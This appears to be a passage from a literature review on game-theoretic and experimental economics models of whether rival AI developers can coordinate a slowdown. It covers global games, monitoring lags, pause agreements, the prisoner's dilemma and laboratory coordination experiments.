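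In a second version, each developer's sighting of A is separate from its private signal of θ. Suppose that each sighting is wrong by less than 0.5, and that developers all slow if θ is below 0.7 and all race otherwise. At θ = 0.6 everyone slows, so every developer sees a share above 0.5, infers that the others are slowing, and joins them. At θ = 0.8 everyone races, every sighting is below 0.5, and each developer does best to race as well. The same reasoning works for a switch at 0.3 or at any other point between 0 and 1, so at θ = 0.6 developers could all slow (if the switch is at 0.7) or all race (if it is at 0.3). Sightings during a slowdown never overlap with sightings during a race, so private sightings reveal what others are doing as well as a public count would.

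Grafenhofer and Kuhle contrast their result with models in which players see the irreversible moves of people who acted earlier. They hold that seeing such moves is equivalent to having information about θ, so sufficiently precise private information still leads to a single equilibrium. This appears to contradict the version with early and late movers, where seeing irreversible moves leads to several equilibria. In both accounts, what the late movers see is information about θ, because the early moves depend only on θ, but the accounts differ in whether the late movers all see the same thing.

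Suppose the private error σ_x is 0.1 and late developers see the early moves with an error of 1 on the bell-curve scale. Each sighting then estimates θ with an error of 0.1. If each late developer has its own sighting with its own error, it can average this estimate with its private signal and reduce its private error to about 0.07. Its information remains private, so there is still only one equilibrium. If instead all late developers see one common reading, the error of 0.1 is public, and a single equilibrium among them would require a private error of at most 0.025. Their private error is 0.1, so several equilibria are possible. Grafenhofer and Kuhle's claim about early moves is therefore right for private sightings but doesn't always hold for public ones.

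*Learning and Strategic Delay in a Dynamic Coordination Game* (Qi, 2022) covers both private and public sightings of other players' actions in one model. Players can invest once, in any of several periods, and cannot take the investment back. Those who wait see more of what others have done, but earn less. With private sightings, however accurate, there is exactly one equilibrium in which players invest when their estimate of the investment's value exceeds that period's threshold. With public sightings, several equilibria can arise even when private information is extremely precise, as Angeletos and Werning found.

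In Qi's model, private sightings make coordination more likely to succeed, because they bring players' estimates closer to the truth and to each other. An option to wait has no effect if players learn nothing while they wait. A sighting of what others did can be more informative than an equally noisy direct look at the circumstances. In the toy game, this would hold whenever σ_x is below 1, because the sighting's error shrinks in proportion to σ_x. But Qi's result covers only threshold strategies, and Qi notes that in a game lasting several periods, players who expect one another to follow some other pattern may have reason to follow it too.

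Two papers by the economist Amil Dasgupta model the choice between acting early and waiting. In *Coordination and delay in global games* (Dasgupta 2007), players can put off an irreversible decision, and those who wait receive accurate private information but a lower payoff. In an earlier working paper, *Coordination, Learning, and Delay* (Dasgupta 2001), investors can join a project on either of two dates. The project needs a critical mass, and late investors earn less. If the noise in the investors' information is small enough, there is only one threshold equilibrium, whether the investors choose when to act or someone else fixes the order.

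As the noise vanishes, the project is most likely to succeed if investors choose when to invest, less likely if everyone must decide on the first date, and least likely if the order is fixed in advance, because a fixed order does not let the most optimistic investors go first. Success is also most likely when the cost of waiting is moderate. When waiting costs little, few investors commit early, and when it costs a lot, those who held back at first have little reason to join later. If a slowdown worked like this project, firms would do better to join when they were ready than to wait for an assigned turn, as long as joining late left them worse off. Dasgupta warns, however, that a global game may no longer have a single equilibrium once this kind of learning is added.

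### A leader whose move everyone sees

In these models, each player is too small to matter alone. Kyriazis and Lou (2022), in *The Signaling Role of Leaders in Global Games*, study a leader and a small number of followers. Each player either invests, for a payoff of v plus the share of the other players who invest, minus 1, or stays out, for a payoff of 0. The leader knows v and moves first, making an irreversible choice that everyone sees. Each follower then decides using a private estimate of v, which has a typical error of σ_F.

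The leader's move is public and perfectly visible, yet there is only one equilibrium in which players use thresholds. In it, the leader invests whenever v is above 0, and every follower copies the leader. If all players moved at the same time, each would invest only if its estimate of v were above about 0.5. A leader therefore lets the group coordinate whenever coordination is worthwhile for everyone.

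This happens because followers can learn about v from the leader's decision to invest. If some followers would still stay out, the leader would invest only if v were large enough to make up for their absence. A follower faces fewer abstainers than the leader did, because the leader is already in. So if investing is worthwhile for the leader, it is also worthwhile for any follower, whatever its private estimate, and no follower has a reason to stay out. The argument works because the leader and its followers want the same thing. A rival that would prefer the others to slow while it kept going could not lead in this way.

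Kyriazis and Lou note that if a large crowd moved first and later players could see its choices perfectly, those players could infer the exact circumstances, and this common knowledge would bring back multiple equilibria. A single leader's yes or no, by contrast, reveals only whether v is above or below a cutoff.

Kyriazis and Lou show that the single threshold equilibrium is the only reasonable outcome only if the followers' private estimates are poor enough. With two followers, σ_F must be above about 0.17, and this limit rises with the number of followers. A badly informed follower relies on the leader's move, which reveals that v is positive and may well be large. A follower with a precise estimate that v is only slightly above 0 learns little from the leader and worries again about what the other followers will do. For some values of v, investing and staying out are then both defensible,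 for the leader as well. This reverses the usual result that precise private signals lead to a single outcome. The outcome can still be unique if the leader's own estimate contains an error, but this requires a condition on both the leader's and the followers' errors, and a few worthwhile investments fail to happen.

Some players may be committed to one action whatever the others do. *Public Communication in Regime Change games* (Lukyanov and Makhmudova, 2025) includes such partisans in a model of protest against a government. In the toy game, if a share α of developers always slows and the others know α, the threshold for a successful slowdown rises from 1 − c to α + (1 − α)(1 − c). With c = 0.5 and α = 0.2, it rises from 0.5 to 0.6. There is still only one equilibrium, because the others know α exactly and do not have to guess how the committed developers will respond to them.

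### Moves made to influence observers

A player that knows others are watching may act to change their behaviour. *Signaling in a Global Game* (Angeletos, Hellwig and Pavan, 2006) models a policymaker who knows how strong a regime is and can, at some loss to itself, take a step visible to everyone that raises the cost of attacking the regime. *The Welfare Effects of Policy Signalling in a Regime Change Game* (Lukyanov, 2025) analyses a version that matches the toy game, except that speculators take the place of developers and a central bank defends a currency. If the currency survives, the bank gains θ minus the size of the attack. The bank can raise c, but doing so lowers its payoff.

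If the bank could not change c, there would be one threshold, 1 − c, and the currency would fall for any θ below it. Suppose that c is 0.2, which makes the threshold 0.8, and that raising c to 0.6 costs the bank 0.08. A bank with θ below 0.08 would lose more by raising c than it could gain by surviving. If speculators expect only banks that intend to defend the currency to raise c to 0.6, they take the rise as proof that θ is at least 0.08, and none of them attacks. If their private estimates of θ can be off by up to 0.1, banks with θ between 0.08 and 0.26 raise c, while stronger banks do not and survive a small attack. The currency then survives for any θ above 0.08.

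Speculators might instead expect the bank to raise c to 0.9, which costs it about 0.25. The currency then survives only for θ above about 0.25. A range of such levels can be equilibria, so raising c makes outcomes self-fulfilling again even though speculators' private signals are unchanged. Weak banks would not raise c to the expected level, so once a bank has done so, no speculator thinks that the currency could fall without an attack, and the elimination argument cannot start.

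A developer that wanted the race to continue could play the central bank's role, for example by cutting its prices so that any rival that slowed would lose more customers. Rivals' reactions would depend on how they interpreted the move. Lukyanov compares this with a heavy police presence, which can lead citizens to infer that a leader fears collapse. If observers have precise private signals, all policymakers do worse in equilibria that require a larger step. If the signals are very noisy, larger steps hurt the policymakers who take them but help somewhat stronger ones who do not, because observers less often read the absence of a step as weakness.

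Kyriazis and Lou attribute the difference between their result and this one partly to incentives, because their leader and followers want the same outcome and the policymaker and attackers here do not. A developer's visible move could have either effect. Rivals who believe the developer shares their interest in slowing can follow its move with confidence. If they suspect it wants something else, the move may have several self-fulfilling interpretations.

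Players can also try to distort what others see. Lukyanov and Makhmudova describe a model by Edmond (2013) in which a government biases the information that reaches its citizens. The citizens know it has reason to do this, but it may still influence them if they cannot fully separate the bias from the facts. In Lukyanov and Makhmudova's own model, a government and an opposition leader pull citizens' private signals in opposite directions, and the citizens take the signals at face value. A government on the verge of collapse uses no propaganda, because survival is worth almost nothing to it by then. The opposition leader still gains a great deal if the government falls, and tries hardest at that point. The leader also tries harder when citizens' private signals are more precise, because citizens then react more uniformly.

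In the toy game, suppose public statements make every developer see θ as 0.1 lower than it is, and nobody notices. With c = 0.5 and σ_x = 0.1, the threshold for a successful slowdown rises from 0.50 to about 0.58. If developers knew the size of the bias, they would subtract it, and the threshold would return to 0.50. Lukyanov and Makhmudova acknowledge that their assumption of naive citizens may overstate the power of propaganda. The overstatement is probably larger for companies that employ people to study their rivals.

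## Models of AI developers who observe one another with a delay

In a global game, developers are unsure how many of them must join a slowdown for it to work. The models that economists built for AI in 2026 mostly leave out that uncertainty. In these models, developers know how dangerous and how profitable the technology is, but may learn only later that a rival has slowed down or sped up. The time between a developer's action and its rivals' learning of it is the *monitoring lag*. Economists use these models to study how short the lag must be for a slowdown to hold.

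### Two firms that can stop for good

*Racing to Ruin* (Fudenberg and Koh, 2026) is motivated by AI executives' statements that they would slow down if their rivals did. Its model has two firms, each of which advances its technology at a constant speed until it stops. Stopping is permanent, on the assumption that rebuilding teams and infrastructure would be too expensive. A firm's profit rises with its own technology and falls with its rival's, and a firm keeps earning after it stops. A disaster can end both firms' profits, but only while at least one firm continues. The probability of disaster per unit of time, the *hazard* λ, depends on the more advanced of the two technologies.

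In the simplest example, a firm with technology t₁ facing a rival with technology t₂ earns e^(αt₁ − βt₂). Continuing for a moment raises the firm's future profits at the rate α but puts them at risk at the hazard rate λ. If the rival's technology stood still, the firm would continue until λ reached α. With α = 0.5 and λ = 0.1e^(0.4t), it would stop at a technology level of about 4.

Treating the rival as frozen overstates the gain from continuing, because a rival that keeps developing cuts into the firm's profits and prolongs the danger. But if each firm sees the other's stop immediately, no equilibrium carries the technology past level 4. If one firm has already stopped when the other reaches 4, the second firm faces a frozen rival and stops too. If both are still developing at 4, each knows that if it stops, the other will see this and stop at once. Continuing would not pay even against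 a frozen rival, and it pays less against an active one, so neither continues. The same reasoning works for any number of firms, starting from the last one still active.

Perfect observation does not necessarily make rivals as cautious as a monopolist. The two stopping points coincide in this example, but they differ when firms compete for market share. With one set of Fudenberg and Koh's parameters, a firm whose rival stayed at its starting point would stop at about 1.9, while the frozen-rival limit is about 3.5. Every equilibrium lies between these values.

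### When news of a stop travels slowly

In a second version of the model, a firm learns of its rival's stop only after a random delay. The detection rate ω is the chance per unit of time that the news arrives, so the average delay is 1/ω. To isolate the effect of the delay, Fudenberg and Koh fix the hazard at λ = 1, above α = 0.5, so both firms would stop immediately if they could see each other perfectly. They also set β = 0.25 and the discount rate r = 0.1.

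Measured in multiples of current profit, an immediate joint stop is worth 1/r = 10 to each firm. Racing until disaster strikes is worth 1/(r + λ − α + β), or about 1.18. Stopping alone, with a rival that never finds out, is worth 1/(r + λ + β), or about 0.74. A firm that stops first gets something between 0.74 and 10, depending on how soon its rival notices. In the meantime the rival's progress erodes its profit and the disaster can still happen. Stopping first is worth exactly as much as racing when

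ω = rα/(λ − α + β) = 1/15

If news takes more than 15 units of time on average to arrive, a firm whose rival races until it learns that the firm has stopped does best to race too. Both firms racing forever is then an equilibrium, and it is certain to end in disaster. Both firms stopping is also an equilibrium, so slow news makes the race self-fulfilling.

A delay of 15 is very long in this example, because disaster strikes racing firms after one unit of time on average. Firms tolerate it because a safe stop is worth much more than a race. With λ = 0.6 and r = 0.3, disaster takes 1.7 units on average, and an average delay of 2.3 is enough to sustain endless racing. A stop is easier to sustain when racing is more dangerous and firms are more patient.

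Once news travels fast enough, every equilibrium ends in a stop, but the stop is delayed because each firm would rather stop second, after confirming that the other has stopped, and gain ground while it waits. With fast news, stopping second raises a firm's payoff by about (α + β)/(rω) compared with stopping first, which is 7.5/ω here. Each unit of time that both firms spend racing lowers each firm's payoff by about 7.5. A firm is therefore willing to keep racing only if its rival stops at a rate of about ω, or after about 1/ω on average. Fudenberg and Koh prove a general version of this result, provided that the hazard stays bounded and a rival's progress always hurts a firm. The technology then overshoots the frozen-rival limit by an amount of order 1/ω, which shrinks to zero as the delay does.

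### Doubts about whether the rival will ever stop

A firm may also suspect that its rival would never stop. Fudenberg and Koh let each firm be either normal or one that races whatever it sees, and ℓ is the odds that a rival is normal. With the numbers above and ω = 0.5, there are three regions.

When ℓ, the odds that the rival is normal, is below about 0.10 (a chance of less than 9%), the firms race forever in every equilibrium. Between 0.10 and 0.21, two normal firms may stop together at once or race forever, depending on what they expect. Above 0.21, a firm would stop first if it thought its rival was waiting for a sign, so racing forever with certainty is no longer an equilibrium. Two normal firms may still race forever, but with a probability of at most (0.21/ℓ)², which is about 4% when the rival is as likely to be normal as not. The thresholds of 0.10 and 0.21 are low because a joint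 stop is worth more than eight times as much as a race.

Faster detection makes stopping first more attractive, because a normal rival follows sooner. But if both firms are supposed to stop at the same moment, a firm also loses less by racing until it confirms that its rival has stopped, so faster detection does not always help. The payoffs below are for ℓ = 0.09, an 8% chance that the rival is normal. The first two columns assume that a normal rival stops now, and the last two assume that it races until it learns of a stop.

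| Average delay | Stop now | Race until the rival's stop is confirmed | Stop first | Race forever |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2.5 | 1.51 | 1.49 | 0.92 | 1.18 |
| 1 | 1.51 | 1.65 | 1.07 | 1.18 |
| 0.5 | 1.51 | 1.75 | 1.20 | 1.18 |

With a delay of 2.5, stopping together is an equilibrium, because waiting to confirm that the rival has stopped is slightly worse. With a delay of 1, waiting is better, so stopping together is no longer an equilibrium. Stopping first is still worse than racing, so the firms race endlessly in every equilibrium. With a delay of 0.5, stopping first is better than racing, so a stop is possible again, with one firm stopping first and the other following.

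The recovery is weak at first. With a delay of 0.5, the upper limit on the probability that two normal firms race forever is still about 90%, and it is 30% even if detection is instant. In this example, the effect also arises only when trust is very low. If the odds are above about 0.13 and detection is already fast enough for a joint stop to be possible, speeding it up further never takes firms through a stage in which racing is the only outcome.

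### Firms that choose their speed

A real developer that pauses keeps its chips and most of its staff, and can start again. *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, by the same two economists, allows for this by letting each firm choose a speed between 0 and 1 at every moment. A safety threshold, which represents progress in safety research and in society's preparations, advances at a fixed speed g below 1. Disaster can strike only while at least one firm is above the threshold. Racing means moving at speed 1, and pacing means keeping level with the threshold.

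Suppose both firms start level with the threshold and the hazard above it is a constant λ. If they pace forever, profits grow at the rate g(α − β) without risk, and each firm's payoff is

P(0) = 1/(r − g(α − β))

If they race forever, profits grow faster but both firms face the hazard, and the payoff is

R(0) = 1/(r − (α − β) + λ)

With α = 0.3, β = 0.2, r = 0.15 and g = 0.5, pacing is worth 10 and racing is worth 1/(0.05 + λ), where λ is the hazard. Racing is worth 14.3 at a hazard of 0.02, 10 at 0.05 and 6.7 at 0.10, so pacing is better when the hazard is above 0.05.

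This comparison does not show which outcomes are equilibria. The paper determines that with separate cutoffs, (1 − g)(α − β) and (1 − g)α, which are 0.05 and 0.15 here. The paper considers strategies that depend only on the firms' current positions relative to each other and to the threshold.

The lower cutoff is the point where the two payoffs cross. Because no rival can move faster than speed 1, a firm that races forever gets at least R(0) whatever the other does. It will not pace forever for a payoff below R(0), so below 0.05 only racing is an equilibrium.

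The upper cutoff for the hazard is (1 − g)α, or 0.15. Suppose a firm is at the threshold and ahead of its rival, which is racing to catch up. By pacing for a while, the leader avoids the hazard but gives up growth at a rate of 0.15. If the hazard is above 0.15, the leader prefers to pace even though the rival never slows, so always racing is no longer an equilibrium and pacing is.

When the hazard is between 0.05 and 0.15, pacing and racing are both equilibria. At a hazard of 0.10, both firms would earn 10 by pacing and 6.7 by racing, yet neither can end the race by slowing down. The paper illustrates this with a firm that has a small lead. If the firm expects its rival to pace after catching up, slowing down leads to permanent safety. If it expects the rival to keep racing, slowing down yields 0.3396 per unit of its initial profit, compared with 0.3448 from racing immediately.

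Faster safety progress lowers both cutoffs. At g = 0.8 they are 0.02 and 0.06, so pacing would be the equilibrium at a hazard of 0.10. But pacing has to begin before the firms are too far ahead of safety. At g = 0.5 and a hazard of 0.10, tied firms that are more than about 1.6 units above the threshold prefer to keep racing, because they would have to pause for more than 3.2 units of time for safety to catch up.

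In the model so far, each firm always sees the other's capabilities. In practice, developers use new AI systems internally before releasing them. The final version of the model therefore adds a fixed lag L before capabilities become visible and start to produce profits and risk. A firm that secretly speeds up can build a lead of (1 − g)L before its rival responds, and it keeps that lead even if the rival then races too.

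The longest lag at which pacing is possible depends on the hazard. If the rates above are per year, the paper's formula gives about one year at a hazard of 0.06 and 5.8 years at 0.10. At 0.15 or above, pacing is possible at any lag, and below 0.05 it is possible at none. The paper suggests that outside evaluators working inside companies, such as the nonprofit METR, could shorten the lag. Greater transparency can make pacing possible, but it doesn't rule out a race, because joint racing remains an equilibrium at every lag in this version. The model assumes that a system creates no risk until its release, which leaves out accidents with internal models.

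### Why faster sight has a different effect here

In the global games of the previous two sections, seeing others' actions more clearly could add a second outcome where private information had left only one. In *Racing to Ruin*, by contrast, seeing others' actions sooner mostly removes an outcome, the endless race.

In a global game, private errors destroy common knowledge, and a public signal of others' behaviour makes up for the loss. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, the hazard and each firm's profits are common knowledge from the beginning, so two outcomes can exist without a public signal. Firms also learn nothing about the risk from a rival's decision to continue. If they had private estimates of the danger, a rival might keep racing because its estimate was low.

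The size of the players also matters. In the toy game, no developer is large enough to lead the others by slowing first. In *Racing to Ruin*, each firm's stop changes what its rival wants to do, as the leader's move does in Kyriazis and Lou's model. In Fudenberg and Koh's model, news of a stop may be late but is never wrong, whereas the shared reading in a global game contains errors.

Finally, *Racing to Ruin* treats a stop as permanent, so a firm that sees its rival stop can safely stop too. In *Cooperating against Catastrophe*, firms can change their speed freely, and both racing and pacing are possible at intermediate hazards even if firms observe each other perfectly. If they observe each other with a lag, better observation can add a pacing equilibrium where racing was the only one, which is closer to the result from global games. *Cooperating against Catastrophe* seems the better guide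 for AI developers, who can restart a paused training run. The conclusion that fast detection rules out an endless race would apply to them only if something made a stop hard to reverse.

### A response window that shrinks

In both of these models, the monitoring lag that a slowdown can tolerate stays the same over time. *Agreements Have a Clock* (Gan, 2026) studies a pause agreed between two rival countries and finds that the tolerable lag shrinks. In the model, the leading country is six months ahead. If it stopped and the follower carried on, the follower would need 12 months to catch up, because at first it advances mainly by picking up the leader's methods, and it has fewer left to pick up as the gap closes.

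During the pause, both countries stop advancing their AI but keep adding computing power, which doubles every six months. A secret programme launched later in the pause therefore takes less time to catch up. The follower would need 12 months if it began at the start of the pause, 8.6 months if it began a year in and 5.7 months if it began two years in, although the visible gap between the countries has not changed. Monitoring that took ten months to discover cheating would be fast enough at the start of the pause but too slow a year later.

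Gan calculates how much monitoring this requires. Mutual restraint is worth 2.5 to each country, an open race 1.0, and a secret advance that nobody answers in time 3.2. A country that the other catches in time ends up in the open race. If inspectors detect cheating at a rate of m per month and the other side has w months to respond, cheating does not pay when

m ≥ ln((3.2 − 1.0)/(2.5 − 1.0))/w ≈ 0.383/w

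With a window of 12 months, the detection rate m must be at least 0.032 per month, which gives only a 32% chance of catching a cheat in time. That is enough to deter cheating because the loss from a race is large. But monitoring costs money, and in the example neither country will pay for a rate above 0.056. The required rate reaches that limit when the window shrinks to 6.9 months. The follower's catch-up time falls below 6.9 months in month 18.9 of the pause, and after that the necessary monitoring costs more than the agreement is worth.

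With a slower response, the date comes earlier, at month 14.8 if restarting development takes one month and month 10.9 if it takes two. Halving the cost of monitoring delays the date to month 31.8, and doubling the cost rules out an agreement from the start. Rivals that are closer together have less time. A follower six months behind with as much computing power as the leader would catch up in 4.4 months, so deterring it would take about 2.7 times as much monitoring.

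The dates depend on payoffs and costs that Gan chose for illustration, and on treating a temporary lead as decisive. In Gan's simulation, a follower that cheats from the start overtakes the paused leader, but the leader still reaches the final level of capability first, after its scheduled restart. With the much higher catastrophe risks of the scenario behind the simulation, an agreement would hold only between months 6.1 and 10.4. Before month 6.1, a race would be so dangerous that the leader would prefer not to respond to cheating. The more robust finding is that a promise to report on rivals' progress within a fixed time can lose its value as computing power grows. As in the model with hidden capabilities, racing remains an equilibrium however good the monitoring is.

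### If the race is a prisoner's dilemma

Countries in Gan's model face a prisoner's dilemma, so a country holds back only if it expects to be detected and to face a response. Some critics of a pause argue that AI competition has the same structure, so seeing rivals slow down changes little.

Abraham, Kavner and Moon (2025), in *A Prisoner's Dilemma in the Race to Artificial General Intelligence*, the RAND analysis, show when this is right. Two countries each choose a normal or an accelerated path to artificial general intelligence (AGI), meaning AI that can replace human thinking at most economically or militarily relevant tasks. The first to develop it gets A and the other gets B. A country on the normal path facing an accelerating rival comes first with probability x, which is below one half. If either accelerates, both bear an expected cost c from the added danger. Accelerating is the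 better choice whatever the rival does if

(0.5 − x)(A − B) > c

With A = 10, B = 4 and x = 0.3, the left side is 1.2. If c is 1, a country that accelerates alone gets 7.2, against 7 if both stay on the normal path, so it would accelerate even after seeing its rival make a binding commitment to go slowly. If c is 2, it gets only 6.2 by accelerating alone, so it would match its rival's restraint. Both paths are then equilibria, and a visible commitment can lead both countries to the better one. The result depends on how large the shared danger is compared with the advantage of coming first.

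Other models place the dividing line elsewhere. *Are we Doomed to an AI Race?* (2026) models two states that each race towards superintelligence or pause, and calculates the costs at which each combination of choices is in the states' own interest. In *The AGI Race and Existential Risk*, firms divide limited resources between speed and safety. Above a critical market size, they race even though achieving AGI has a negative expected value for them.

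The objection is weaker when the players meet repeatedly. A country can then stay on the normal path for as long as its rival does and accelerate permanently once the rival deviates, although Abraham and colleagues stress that this requires detecting the deviation. Suppose c = 1, as in the prisoner's dilemma above, and each round before AGI arrives gives a country a payoff of 1 if both go slowly, 0.5 if both accelerate and 1.5 if it accelerates alone. Their formula implies that restraint can last unless the chance of AGI arriving within a round exceeds roughly three quarters. Since a round is the time a rival needs to respond, a shorter monitoring lag makes restraint easier to sustain, and this matters most when AGI seems close. Similarly, pacing in *Cooperating against Catastrophe* is possible at intermediate hazards even though a firm could gain ground by speeding up.

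The forum post *Why I Think Pause is Impossible* rejects this solution, arguing that the race ends once someone builds an AI that rivals can no longer catch, so there may be no later round in which to punish cheating. It adds that pausing would be the wrong choice even if the game went on and inspectors could verify compliance, because the worst regret from pausing, permanent subordination to a rival that cheated, is greater than the worst regret from cheating, a limited penalty.

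The first argument is convincing when a single secret advance could be decisive, which is also when Gan's agreement breaks down. The second is weaker because it relies on the possibility of secret cheating, which verification is supposed to remove, and on a prize worth winning. In the comments, a reader objected that the AI itself might end up in control, leaving no human winner, so a country with a realistic view of the danger would not be tempted to cheat. The author conceded that the argument assumes winning has positive value, but replied that a real pause and a secret advance could look alike from outside.

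Where visibility matters, its effect depends on what rivals can see. *Prizes, Shared Hazard, and the Speed of Frontier AI* (Gan, 2026) models three laboratories that compete for a commercial prize. In an illustrative calibration, the laboratories take 18 months to get from AI that automates machine-learning engineering to AI that surpasses experts in every field. A common limit on research would extend this to 69 months. If one laboratory adopts the limit alone, its rivals also slow down, but by less than they would under a common limit.

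In this model, the laboratories would slow to the common pace if each immediately published all its findings about capabilities, because none could get ahead. Gan notes that real publication falls short of this, because findings come out late and incomplete and also reach foreign competitors. Merely observing a rival's behaviour does not remove the lead that racing is meant to secure. Auditing the laboratories' safety work would not slow the race, because each would still gain as much from speed.

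It is hard to tell from what AI developers say whether they are in a prisoner's dilemma or a coordination game. In both games, every player prefers a joint slowdown to a joint race, so one would expect an executive in either to say he would pause if everyone else did. The games differ in what a developer does after its rivals have visibly slowed down.

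## Laboratory experiments on public signals and coordination

In a laboratory, many groups can play the same game, and experimenters can control what each player sees and watch what players do once others have visibly moved. History is less helpful because, as Cheung and Friedman (2008) point out in *Speculative Attacks*, each crisis ends only one way, and nobody can tell whether the same circumstances could have ended differently. Most of the experiments below copy the currency-attack game, in which attacking corresponds to slowing down.

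### Common and private information

Heinemann, Nagel and Ockenfels (2002), in *Speculative Attacks and Financial Architecture*, tested the basic global game in the laboratory. They ran 25 sessions in Frankfurt and Barcelona with 15 participants each, mostly business and economics undergraduates. Each person chose 160 times between two options. Option A paid a fixed 20 or 50 points. Option B paid Y points if enough of the group chose it and nothing otherwise. The computer drew Y at random between 10 and 90, and a higher Y also reduced the number of people needed. In most sessions, B required ten of the 15 when Y was 40 and five when it was 60. In 13 sessions everyone saw Y. In the other 12, each participant saw only a private estimate of Y that could be off by up to 10.

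If A pays 20 and everyone sees Y, then in theory there are two equilibria for any Y between 20 and 76, one where everyone chooses A and one where everyone chooses B. This could make behaviour erratic, either because a group succeeds at one time and fails at another with the same Y, or because different groups settle on very different habits.

Neither happened much. Within a group, the range of Y in which some attempts succeeded and others failed was on average 2.55 points wide with common information and 3.68 with private information, a difference of borderline significance at the 10% level. The point above which B succeeded did differ between groups. When A paid 20, it ranged from about 33 to 48 for groups that saw Y, but it varied almost as widely, from about 38 to 50, for groups that did not. The published version, *The Theory of Global Games on Test* (2004), concludes that behaviour was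 about equally predictable under both conditions.

With common information, groups began to succeed at values of Y about 2.5 points lower than with private estimates, which made success about 3 percentage points more likely. Participants also often chose B at lower values than theory predicts. With private estimates and a fixed payment of 50, the average participant switched to B at an estimate of 57, against a predicted 66. With a payment of 20, both figures were about 42. A higher fixed payment discouraged B under both information conditions, just as a higher cost c discourages slowing in the toy game.

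Heinemann and colleagues suggest that limited reasoning explains why common information made so little difference. Earlier experiments indicate that people work through no more than about three layers of beliefs about beliefs, so a number that everyone sees on a screen doesn't become common knowledge in the strict sense. With common information, participants behaved roughly as if each of the others would choose B with a probability of two thirds. The researchers fitted this figure to the data afterwards.

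Past experience also mattered. When the fixed payment was 20, groups that had first played with a payment of 50 began to succeed at values of Y about 5 points lower than groups that started with 20. Success needed fewer people under the higher payment, and achieving it may have taught these groups to trust one another.

### Watching others choose

In that experiment, the public information came from the experimenter, and participants learned how many had chosen B only after each round. Costain (2007) argues in *A Herding Perspective on Global Games and Multiplicity* that more than one outcome becomes possible again if most players see a few earlier choices before making their own. Costain, Heinemann and Ockenfels tested this idea in the laboratory, and Cheung and Friedman summarize the results. Success became steadily more likely as circumstances improved when participants chose simultaneously,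 but outcomes fell into two separate clusters when they chose one after another. This is the clearest laboratory sign that seeing others act can make an outcome harder to forecast from the circumstances alone.

Cheung and Friedman had groups of 4 to 11 students in Santa Cruz, California, play 90-second rounds in which they could switch between waiting and attacking at any time. Waiting earned a steady income. Attacking earned nothing until enough players were attacking at once, when each attacker received a bonus equal to the income from a full round of waiting. The number needed started above the size of the group and then fell, usually to between 60% and 90% of it. Some screens plotted the number attacking, updated every half-second, some plotted the number needed, and others plotted both or neither.

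Seeing the count made groups more likely to attack together. By the time the number of players needed had fallen to three quarters of the group, more than 70% of attacks had succeeded if players saw both lines, compared with about 20% if they saw neither. Groups that saw one line fell in between. In the 193 periods in which all players had equal weight, displaying the count multiplied the chance of success at any moment by about 2.5 to 3.6, depending on the statistical model. A count that was off by up to two players worked about as well as an exact one. This fits Angeletos and Werning's result that even an inaccurate reading of others' behaviour can matter.

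Players were more likely to join an attack that was closer to succeeding. With both lines on the screen, a waiting player whose own switch would complete the attack switched within the next half-second about 12% of the time. The figure was below 1% when the attack needed seven more players as well. Some players also attacked briefly and then withdrew, apparently to invite others to join at little cost to themselves. A short, visible pause by an AI developer might similarly invite rivals to pause, provided they noticed it before it ended.

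Attacks went from unlikely to likely to succeed when participants saw the count and the requirement together. That change alone does not show that outcomes became unpredictable, but sessions differed a good deal. In one, attacks usually succeeded almost as soon as they became possible, while in others few succeeded. Each group may have settled on its own expectations, but the differences could also reflect who happened to take part.

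In another 151 periods, one player had the weight of three or five ordinary players. The large player's presence shortened the time to success by almost 30% when players could not see the count and by only about 6% when they could, although both estimates are statistically weak. Large players usually joined later than ordinary players, when the attack was closer to succeeding, unlike the leader in Kyriazis and Lou's model.

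The payoffs limit the comparison with AI because the bonus went only to players who were attacking at the moment of success. This gave players a strong reason to join just in time. A slowdown that held would also protect developers that had kept racing, so the last developers to join would have less reason to do so.

### Failed attempts and uninformed announcements

A failed attempt is also a public signal that players produce themselves. If 40% of developers slowed down and the slowdown collapsed, everyone would learn that θ was at least 0.4. *Coordination and learning in dynamic global games* (Shurchkov, 2012) studied this with a two-stage game in which participants could attack again after a failure. In the first stage they attacked more than theory predicts, mainly because they expected others to attack. After a failure they became more cautious, and more precise new information made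 them bolder again. Shurchkov's 2008 doctoral thesis, *Essays in macroeconomics and experiments*, likewise attributes the effect of learning mainly to beliefs about what others would do.

The thesis also describes a direct test for multiple equilibria, in which an outsider who knows nothing about the circumstances makes an announcement. If there is only one equilibrium, the announcement gives nobody a reason to change, but if there are several, it can suggest which one to expect. The announcement had a significant effect only where theory allows several equilibria. In the published version, *Public announcements and coordination in dynamic global games* (2016), Shurchkov reports that it significantly changed the probability of a successful attack under those conditions.

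This test detects multiple equilibria even if every group would settle on the same one when left alone, whereas Heinemann and colleagues' comparison requires groups to behave differently. The test also implies that a call for an AI slowdown could change developers' behaviour without telling them anything new about the risks, but only if a slowdown and a race were both already possible.

Fehr, Heinemann and Llorente-Saguer (2017) replaced the announcement with random signals that had no bearing on the game. Groups came to follow conspicuous public signals, so their choices depended on chance. Private signals weakened the influence of the public ones. An observer who saw the public signal and knew that the group followed it could forecast the outcome well, though the group's behaviour would look erratic to someone who didn't know the signal.

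### Prices and talk

Players can also produce signals by trading or talking before they choose. Qu (2013), in *How Do Market Prices and Cheap Talk Affect Coordination?*, compared a market with cheap talk (free, non-binding messages) in an investment game whose participants were unsure about both the circumstances and one another. Cheap talk improved coordination because participants could signal that they were willing to invest. The market did not, because participants expected coordination to fail and that expectation made it fail.

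In Angeletos and Werning's theory, a price can make both good and bad outcomes possible, but the theory does not predict which one players will reach. In Qu's experiment, the price did not help players reach the good outcome. If the same held in AI, investors and developers who all saw chip prices might still expect a race and produce one, while nonbinding statements of willingness to slow might do more to help them slow down.

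Whether statements help players coordinate depends on whether listeners believe them. Cabrales, Drouvelis and colleagues (2025), in *Communicating in a Coordination Game with Private Information*, used the Battle of the Sexes, a game in which two players want to coordinate but each prefers a different outcome. Each player's preferences were private, and one or both players could send a message before playing. About 80% of messages were truthful, and players earned more when only one of them sent a message.

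A speaker in a coordination game gains from coordinating with the listener, and so has a reason to be honest. The same is true in the toy game for a developer that would slow if enough others did. In a prisoner's dilemma, by contrast, a developer planning to race would gain a great deal by persuading others to slow, and its rivals would have little reason to believe a promise it could break without being seen.

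### An experimental AI race

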